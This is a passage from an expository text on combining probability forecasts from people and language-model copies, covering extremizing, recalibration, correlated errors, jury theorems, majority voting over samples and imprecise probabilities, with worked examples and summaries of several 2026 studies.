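Averaging can even improve calibration if the original reports are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, studied forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, where an overconfident forecaster gives too narrow a range. They showed that averaging tends to widen the range, which partly offsets the overconfidence. They think this helps explain why such a simple method has done so well in practice. But the amount of widening depends on how much the forecasters differ, and it may not match their overconfidence.

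### Pushing the average back out

The usual fix is to move the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. One version multiplies the pool's log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which is the same as raising its odds to that power. The geometric pool of two reports of 0.7 is 0.7. A factor of 1.5 raises it to 0.78, and a factor of 2 raises it to 0.84. For any two reports, a factor of 2 gives the same result as the multiplicative pool.

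*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper by Baron, Mellers and colleagues, gives two justifications. One is that each forecaster lacks some of the information that the others have, as in the example with two agents. The other is that random errors pull the average towards 0.5, because a probability near 1 has much more room to fall than to rise. Suppose the right odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95, and random error makes one copy's odds eight times too high and another's eight times too low. The copies report 0.99 and 0.71, which average 0.85. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.95 again. So a coordinator that averages log-odds mostly avoids the problem of random errors, but not the problem of missing information.

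How far the combined probability should move toward 0 or 1 depends on how the forecasters' evidence is related. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's examples, two independent quantities x and y determine the probability of an event, and each forecaster knows only one of them. The probability is Φ(x + y), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. If x and y also follow that distribution, a forecaster who knows only x should report Φ(x/√2). If both forecasters report 0.7, x and y are both 0.74, and the event's probability is Φ(1.48), or 0.93, which has about 3 times the log odds of 0.7. Each forecaster's 0.7 allowed for not knowing the other quantity, and pooling removes that uncertainty as well as adding support. Two calibrated reports of 0.7 can therefore justify a combined probability of 0.7, 0.84 or 0.93, depending on whether they repeat the same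 evidence, give independent evidence of the truth, or describe separate contributions to the outcome.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremizing is more precisely a push away from the prior probability, though people often describe it as a push towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. The two descriptions can imply opposite corrections. Suppose only 10% of claims are true, and two agents with independent evidence both report 0.3. Each agent's evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9. Both pieces together raise them by a factor of 15, to a probability of 0.62, so pushing 0.3 towards 0 would move it away from the right answer. The simple multiplicative pool also fails, giving 0.16, because it assumes a common prior (the credence the agents shared before their evidence diverged) of 0.5.

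Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, propose a linear version, which multiplies the average's distance from the overall mean of the outcomes by a constant factor. In the table of 1,000 claims, moving every average 1.72 times as far from 0.5 makes all three rows correct. The paper also strengthens the case against unadjusted averages by showing that even when each forecast is exactly what some body of information would justify, no body of information would justify their weighted average.

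Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool. It averages the reports and then passes the average through a curve that runs from 0 to 1, the cumulative beta distribution. Two parameters set the curve's shape. If both are 1, the curve is a straight line and changes nothing. If both are 3, an average of x becomes

10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵,

which turns 0.7 into 0.84, 0.3 into 0.16, and leaves 0.5 alone. Unequal parameters push one end more than the other, which helps when true claims are rare. Ranjan and Gneiting fitted the curve and the weights to past cases, and illustrated the method on forecasts of rain from the US National Weather Service and from statistical models.

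A third approach is to recalibrate the pool directly. For example, the coordinator checks what fraction of past claims with a pooled probability near 0.7 turned out true. With few past claims, it helps to fit a simple curve instead of estimating each level separately. One such method is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant. A slope above 1 extremizes forecasts, a slope below 1 pulls them towards 0.5, and the constant corrects for forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

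None of these repairs recovers the information that averaging discards. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average as two reports of 0.7. If the evidence is independent and half of all claims are true, the right answers are 0.9 and 0.84, but any curve applied to the average gives both cases the same number. Gneiting and Ranjan say that ideally one would combine the forecasters' information and forecast from that. They concede that this is rarely possible with human experts, who often can't identify what their intuitions are based on. AI agents can at least pass on the documents they have read.

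Someone must also choose the settings for all the repairs. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the worry that, because the extremizing factor is a free parameter, an analyst can find a value that fits past questions well without any reason to expect it to work on new ones. The theorem gives a direction for the adjustment only when the reports are already calibrated. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore asks when one should also consider anti-extremizing, which pulls the average towards the middle.

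### When the reports share an error

Suppose five copies have misread the same document, and each reports 0.7 for claims of which only half are true. Averaging their reports gives 0.7, which is as wrong as each copy is alone. Multiplying their odds gives 0.99. Extremizing treats agreement as a sign of extra evidence, but here the copies agree because they made the same mistake.

Zou and Liu (2026) give a precise version of this failure in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They asked language models to guess the coefficients of statistical models before seeing the data, such as how strongly a home's size predicts its price. Each guess had a best estimate and a standard deviation, which together describe a bell curve. The multiplicative pool multiplies these curves. If K curves have the same width, their product is a bell curve centred on the average best estimate, with 1/K of the variance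 of each.

Their theorem shows that if the guesses have independent errors of the stated size, and nobody had any other information about the coefficient, the pooled curve is exactly the right conclusion. If the guesses also share a fixed bias, the centre of the pool converges to the truth plus the bias, while the variance still shrinks as 1/K. As more guesses are added, the chance that the pool's stated range contains the truth therefore approaches zero.

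Pooling guesses that share a bias quickly makes the resulting ranges too narrow. Suppose each guess has a standard deviation of 1 and all of them are too high by 1 on average. A 90% range from one guess contains the truth 74% of the time. A range from four pooled guesses contains it 36% of the time, and a range from sixteen only 1%.

Zou and Liu then measured how similar the errors of real models are. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on problems that included California house prices, the progression of diabetes and home sales in New York City from mid-2026. The correlations between errors were:

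- 0.93 to 0.99 over all the repeated answers
- 0.89 to 0.99 between the two companies' models
- 0.92 to 0.99 across different wordings of the request

Averaging 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than using one. Multiplying them gave ranges that contained the truth less often as the number of answers grew.

A coefficient in these models is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, but the language models tended to give the effect of each feature on its own. Much of their shared error came from this mistake. For instance, homes with more bedrooms cost more largely because they are bigger, so an extra bedroom in a home of the same size may add little to the price. On the California data, the mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error. Removing it lowered the correlations between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78, so the models also made partly independent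 errors that the shared mistake had hidden.

Zou and Liu recommend averaging the centres and setting the variance to the average stated variance plus the variance between the answers. This doesn't remove the bias, but it keeps the reported certainty from rising just because someone asked more times. The stated uncertainty still needs checking, because the models' 95% ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem.

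The study's main weakness is that most of its measurements come from one small, cheap model. Claude Opus 4.7 gave only three answers per problem, on five of the six main problems, and Zou and Liu didn't measure how strongly the errors of different frontier models correlate. Asking for coefficients is also unusual, so the correlations may not carry over to forecasts of events. But the theorem holds without correlations this high, because any bias that stays the same from copy to copy will eventually dominate.

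### Tests on language models' forecasts

Three experiments from 2026 show the direction of the correction in practice. Their results are easier to compare as factors that multiply the average log-odds of two reports, where a factor of 2 is again equivalent to multiplying the two reports' odds together.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studied 30 pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Six pairs were tested on each of five tasks: exam questions, yes-or-no questions about a text, hate-speech detection, and two tasks that involve identifying an author's stance. Each model answered alone, read its partner's reasoning and answered again. The researchers first calibrated every confidence score on separate validation questions. A model's second answer replaced its first only if its confidence had risen by more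 than a fitted threshold.

They then combined the two surviving answers. If the models agreed, the system added their log-odds, as the multiplicative pool does. If they disagreed, it chose the more confident answer and subtracted the other model's log-odds. The combined confidences were too high even though every input was calibrated. The researchers therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount, fitted on the validation questions. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two models gave the same answer with confidence 0.8 each, their combined confidence would be 0.94 without a discount and 0.86 with the median discount.

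The discount cut the expected calibration error nearly in half, from 0.100 to 0.055 when the confidences came from the probabilities the model gave to its own text, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the researchers asked the model for a number. This measure groups forecasts by probability, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps. The ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, so the main problem with the pooled confidences had been their scale rather than their order.

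Multiplying the sum of two log-odds by 0.65 is the same as multiplying their average by 1.3. So Elahi and colleagues' calibrated models needed some extremizing, as Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem implies, but much less than independent evidence would justify. The models had read each other's reasoning, so their evidence was bound to overlap somewhat.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of real events without first calibrating the models. The forecasts came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects predictions before the answers are known. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 forecasters, and the members of each group had at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions in common. In each group, they tried to match the best forecaster by combining two weaker ones, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted the weights on half of the questions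 and tested them on the other half.

They compared two learned rules. The linear rule is w₁p + w₂q, capped at 1, and the log-odds rule adds the two log-odds with weights w₁ and w₂. The weights can't be negative but don't have to add up to 1, so both rules can change the overall level of confidence as well as the balance between the models. The percentages show how many pairs did at least as well as the group's best forecaster:

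| Rule | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 68.9% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| Plain average | 6.2% | 24.2% |
| Average of log-odds | 4.6% | 27.9% |

At least one pair matched the best forecaster's Brier score in 11 of the 16 groups under the learned linear rule and in 8 under the learned log-odds rule. Those counts are biased upward because the researchers picked the best pair using the test questions. The percentages for all pairs don't have this bias.

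The weights are more informative about calibration. When both models report the same probability, the log-odds rule multiplies its log-odds by the sum of the two weights. For the best pair in each group, this sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, with a median of 1.01. It was above 1 in nine groups and below 1 in seven, so these models needed extremizing about as often as they needed the opposite. None of the 16 pairs came close to the factor of 2 that multiplication requires. The factor is lower here than in Elahi and colleagues' study, probably because raw forecasts are often overconfident, which offsets the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

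The linear rule probably succeeded less because it averages than because it can correct the models' bias towards yes. In 12 of the 16 groups, the linear weights of the best pair added up to less than 1, and in one group they added up to 0.66. In that group, two reports of 0.5 become 0.33 and two reports of 0.9 become 0.60. The log-odds rule has no constant term, so it leaves two reports of 0.5 at 0.5, however often the models overestimate the chance of yes. A log-odds rule with a constant might have closed much of the gap between the two rules.

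Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibrating single models would be enough. They applied Platt scaling, which has a constant, to each weaker forecaster separately. The best recalibrated forecaster matched the group's best original forecaster in 7 of 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore added something that recalibration alone didn't. Adding more models helped little. The linear rule succeeded in 12 groups with three models, but fell back to 11 with four or five.

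Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a harder case, in which models had to forecast without internet access. Fifteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main problem with this kind of test is contamination, meaning that a model may remember the answer to a question settled before its training data ended. Douven therefore scored the pooling rules on the 94 questions settled after 1 September 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended, and used the other 160 to train two learned rules, a logistic regression and a small neural network.

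The Brier scores on the 94 clean questions were:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the models | 0.343 |
| Average of the models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The average of fifteen models was clearly worse than no forecast. Averaging log-odds was worse still, scoring 0.360 for the ten models that ran in the cloud, against 0.312 for the plain average (lower is better). This would be expected if the models were overconfident, because averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more influence.

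Adjusting the average would not have helped much either. A true statement had a higher average forecast than a false one only 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. When forecasts don't separate true statements from false ones, extremizing them makes the score worse, and recalibration can at best move them all close to 0.5.

The logistic regression did better by giving the models different weights. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy, but correlated moderately (0.48) with how independent its errors were. Douven concludes that the gain comes from complementary errors.

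Much of the improvement over averaging could also come simply from never being confident. The regression beat the constant answer of 0.5 by only 0.009, and it had a lower error than the average on just 46 of the 94 questions. Its advantage came from a minority of questions on which the average was badly wrong. Douven also found a formula using only two models that scored 0.243. It applies the logistic function to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's, so its answer always lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

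Contamination would have hidden most of this. Every model with enough questions from before and after its cutoff was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on the earlier ones. On a set of 208 mostly contaminated questions, the average of the cloud models had a Brier score of 0.254, and the average of the small local models was 36% worse. On the clean questions, the difference was 9%. Confident forecasts would usually be right on contaminated questions, so a coordinator that learned its correction from them would rely too heavily on confident forecasts for new questions.

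### Which way should the correction go?

When copies have read the same documents and differ only through random variation in reasoning, averaging their log-odds removes the noise. A factor of 1 is then right unless the model is miscalibrated, in which case the pooled probability will be too. The coordinator should correct this after pooling, not before. Noise often makes a single answer overconfident, so recalibrating single answers moves them towards 50%. If the coordinator then averages 20 of them, the noise cancels but the correction for it remains, which leaves the pooled probability underconfident.

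When models have different evidence, their combined probability should be pushed away from their common prior, and the push should be smaller the more their evidence overlaps. Elahi and colleagues' median of 1.3 is a plausible factor for two calibrated models that share some of their information.

With different training, the direction isn't known in advance. Models that make different mistakes can justify some extremizing, while models that learned the same mistake need a pull towards the middle or a shift in one direction. Peng and colleagues' factors fell on both sides of 1 for this kind of disagreement. (Their forecasters also differed in prompts and in the information they received, so training wasn't the only cause.)

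To find the right factor, we need questions with known answers and the reports that the same arrangement of agents gave beforehand. Rerunning the copies without known answers shows how much they vary, but not which errors they share. Zou and Liu's models agreed closely, which someone who didn't know the true coefficients could easily have taken as a sign that they were right. The answers should also date from after the models' training cutoffs, and related questions should be used either all for fitting or all for testing. In their main split, Peng and colleagues assigned subquestions at random, so one part of a question about rain in two cities could be used for fitting and the other for testing.

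Smaller calibration errors take more questions to detect. If the pooled probability is 0.7 on each of 100 questions, chance alone moves the share of true claims by about 4.6 percentage points in either direction. So 100 questions are enough to tell 70% from 84%, the gap in the example with two agents, but telling 70% from 73% as reliably would take about 2,000. A coordinator with a few hundred clean questions can therefore fit one factor and one constant for the whole pool, but separate weights for fifteen models will be much less reliable. Douven suggests at least 200 to 300 clean questions for future studies, which would also let researchers train the learned rules without contaminated data.

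## What do agreement and disagreement among models tell us?

Suppose nine models check a faulty step in a proof, and each has a 30% chance of missing the fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, all nine will approve the step about once in 50,000 times. If they always make the same mistakes, all nine will approve it 30% of the time, and eight of the nine checks add no information. Real panels fall between these extremes, and in most measurements they are much closer to the second.

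### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group taking a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. Condorcet assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half (competence), and that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is (independence). It follows that a larger group is right more often, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

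For an odd number N of voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

over every h greater than N/2, where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, three voters are right 78% of the time and nine are right 90% of the time. With 101 voters, the chance of a wrong majority is below 0.04%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

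Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Suppose all the voters have read the same misleading document. Given the document, their votes may still be independent if they each interpret it separately, but each voter is then probably wrong about this question, so the competence assumption fails instead. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension between the two assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem's more modest conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable, is easier to defend than the claim that huge groups are infallible.

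For example, suppose a fifth of all questions are misleading, and each voter is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of nine is right 80% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if each voter had a 70% chance of being right on every question. A majority of a million does no better, because it gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

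### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians have long had a similar problem. Interviewing five people from one household reveals less about a country than interviewing five from different households, because members of a household tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish worked out a correction for this in the 1960s, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives it for the answers of language models.

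Let each of k voters have an error rate e, and record a 1 for each voter who is wrong and a 0 for each who is right. Each of these numbers has a variance of e(1 − e). Let φ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together. The covariance of two voters' errors is then φ × e(1 − e). The variance of the number of wrong votes is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

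k × e(1 − e) + k(k − 1) × φ × e(1 − e)

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of votes that are wrong:

e(1 − e) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For m independent voters, this variance would be e(1 − e) / m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

and this m is the effective number of votes. With nine voters and φ = 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so at this correlation even a thousand voters are worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

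The formula measures how noisy the share of wrong votes is. It does not give the accuracy of the majority, which also depends on how good the voters are and how their errors cluster. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate accuracy directly for a simple kind of shared error. In their model, each voter has a hidden score for each question, made up of a part that all the voters share (how hard the question is) and a private part. A voter is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. If each voter has accuracy α and any two hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even the best rule for combining infinitely many votes has an error rate of

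Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is again the chance that a standard normal draw is below z. For voters who are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.4, the error rate never falls below 9%.

They also prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. This no longer holds when errors are correlated, because a weaker model that makes different mistakes can improve the panel more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the rest.

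### Panels of different models

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test had 1,000 questions. For each one, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had also answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

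To find out what independent voting would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook each answer for each of the others, separately for easy, medium and hard questions. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes independently at those rates. Kohli repeated the comparison on a second set of sentence pairs, on questions about which of two explanations is more plausible, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses to a request.

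| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (second set) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main test, the majority vote of the nine judges was 22 points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of those. With independent errors, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous questions instead of 9.1%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

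The low number of effective votes seems to hold even though many of these questions don't have a clear answer. If people split 51 to 49 and all nine models give the minority's answer, the study counts nine shared errors where there may be only a reasonable difference in interpretation. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a human vote, it was worth 1.99. The 22-point shortfall is less typical, since the shortfall on RewardBench was 6.8 points.

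Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges voted independently. Removing judges worked better in some cases. The panel became 1.3 points more accurate without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

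Newer models may be even more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.5. The study doesn't identify the cause, but it may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of models that are nearly always right.

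The frontier judges' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the small models. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the effective number of votes to 3.8. However, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A coordinator that maximises the effective number of votes can therefore have a less accurate panel.

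Correlation also distorts comparisons between AI systems. If ten judges each compare the outputs of two systems on 100 requests, the votes on each request are correlated, so counting all 1,000 votes as separate observations overstates the evidence. In one such comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the difference between the systems looked statistically significant when each vote counted as an observation, but not when each request did. On one category of requests, the two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of their resampled comparisons.

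Developers' model families matter more when one family dominates the panel. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images and found that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Five of the 17 belonged to one family, and on some questions models from the same family outvoted the best model when it was right. Bugaud tried having each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. On one benchmark, the majority had overruled a correct best model on 2.5% of questions, and this method corrected 26% of those. But accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the much larger group of questions that the majority had been getting right, which roughly cancelled the gain. A version that gave more weight to accurate families scored 87.2%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary weighted voting.

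A majority can also do worse than its best member because the other members are weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it.

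That 98.4% is weak evidence of what the group knows, because if fifteen models had each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The majority result is better than it first looks, since the average model was right on 74.6% of the questions and the majority beat 11 of the 15. Taking a majority is therefore reasonable for someone who can't tell which model is best. Anyone who has a few hundred questions with known answers could find the best model and use that instead.

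### Many samples from one model

Unlike a panel of different models, copies of one model give answers that can vary independently but only around an error that all the copies share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the random variation from the shared error using Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2.

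They divided the error of each answer into three parts: the model's average error over all questions, its additional typical error on this question, and the remaining error in that one answer. Averaging a model's answers to the same question (on a logarithmic scale) can reduce only the last part. Suppose a model's answers to a question are typically 100 times too high, and individual answers scatter around that by a factor of about 4. Averaging 30 answers reduces the scatter to a factor of about 1.3, but the average is still about 100 times too high.

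Each model's answers to a question shared an error. Apart from that shared error, their errors were almost uncorrelated, so the samples behaved as independent draws. But for the typical model, the shared error accounted for 90.6% of the variance in its errors across questions. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% for the typical model and 5.4% at most. If the answers had been right on average for each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

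The samples were independent in the sense that, once we know how far off the model usually is on a question, one answer's error doesn't help predict another's. Their errors were still highly correlated across questions, because any two samples are far off on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.906, 30 samples are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones. The same kind of shared bias made Zou and Liu's pooled ranges too narrow.

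Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, spread the answers out but changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. Using different models helped more. The correlation between single answers from two different models was 0.59, and a team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, though this tendency explained only 17% of the shared error in the typical model.

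The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with their extended reasoning modes switched off. Frontier models that reason at length may have smaller shared errors on such questions. They could also look up relevant figures, which might change the shared error.

### When a majority vote over samples helps

Answers that are names or options can't be averaged, so the usual method is to sample many answers and return the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore helps when that answer is right, and hurts when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

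The right answer can win a vote without a majority of the samples, as long as it is more common than any other answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A vote over 100 samples is almost always right. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time, a vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and more samples will bring that close to zero.

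Voting worked well in an early test that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school math problems with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found almost no gain from voting on the same kind of problem, using 13 small models that were asked for the answer before the explanation. A single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right 54.4% of the time.

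Part of the difference is probably that PaLM reasoned before answering. A slip in a long calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, while correct calculations all lead to the same one. When a model answers immediately, its samples mostly repeat its first guess. Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove that when there are two possible answers, voting over any large number of samples can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the average accuracy and ρ is the correlation across questions between the correctness of two samples. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, that is 4.2 percentage points.

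*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single samples with votes over 64 samples on a hard science benchmark, using small models from two families. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems. It can do this and still raise the overall score. Suppose that on six problems out of ten, the right answer appears in 20% of samples and a wrong answer is more common, and on the other four, the right answer appears in 60%. A single sample gets 36% of the problems right on average. A large vote gets the first six wrong and the other four right, for a score of 40%.

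Voting helps less with strong reasoning models, because a model that reasons well tends to repeat the same answer even when it is wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured this effect, and also found that reasoning models are wrong less often, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to fix. The paper tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting rarely changed the answer, and when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

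A system could instead use further reasoning or a second model to decide when to overrule the majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, from regressions, which do the opposite. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, so a method that corrects many answers can still look useless if it introduces about as many errors. Overrides from a second model could improve on a weaker model's votes, but the study didn't establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

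None of these limits apply if something can check the answers. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes the checker is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. A majority vote over the same attempts would be useless, because 99% of them fail.

### What the average hides

A pooled probability doesn't show how much the models disagree. If two copies give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5, but only in the first case is each copy confident of its answer.

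We can separate the two cases by measuring uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a forecast p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average forecast. One part of it is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, and the rest is due to disagreement:

| Reports | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
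|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The same split works with squared errors. The average forecast has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the first pair, this is the sum of the forecasts' average variance, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance between the forecasts, 0.4² = 0.16. For the second pair, the average variance is 0.25 and the variance between the forecasts is zero.

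The size of the disagreement between two copies can help a coordinator decide what to do next. If the copies report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it makes sense to compare what they have read and how they reasoned, because at least one of them has evidence the other lacks or has made a mistake. If both report 0.5, comparing them is less useful, and the coordinator probably needs new evidence.

Researchers often call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes the randomness within each probability distribution as aleatoric, meaning due to chance in the world, and the spread of the set of distributions as epistemic, meaning due to a lack of knowledge. These labels can mislead when applied to language models. Two copies may both give 0.5 to the claim that an obscure politician was born in an even-numbered year. The birth year is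 already fixed, so the copies are uncertain only because they don't know it, but the split would classify all their uncertainty as aleatoric. If every copy confidently repeats the same mistake, both parts are close to zero.

Disagreement is therefore more useful as a warning than agreement is as a reassurance. On Kohli's main test, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 questions, and at least one judge dissented on 251 of those. Sending every question with a dissent to a human would have caught 90% of the panel's errors, but the human would have had to review 681 questions, and the 29 unanimous errors would still have been missed.

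### Leaving a conflict open

A coordinator can preserve a disagreement by keeping all the reports instead of averaging them. Philosophers and statisticians have developed this idea under the name of imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise state of belief to a committee whose members each give every claim a single probability. A claim's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any member gives it. When evidence comes in, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule, so the whole range moves.

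The best-known motivation for representing a belief as a range of probabilities is an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If the probability of blue is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, both choices fit a preference for bets with known odds.

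A wide range of probabilities can come from too little evidence or from conflicting evidence, and it differs from indifference in both cases. If one of two bets improves by a dollar, someone who was indifferent between them will choose it, but someone who was undecided because the probabilities are unclear may still be undecided.

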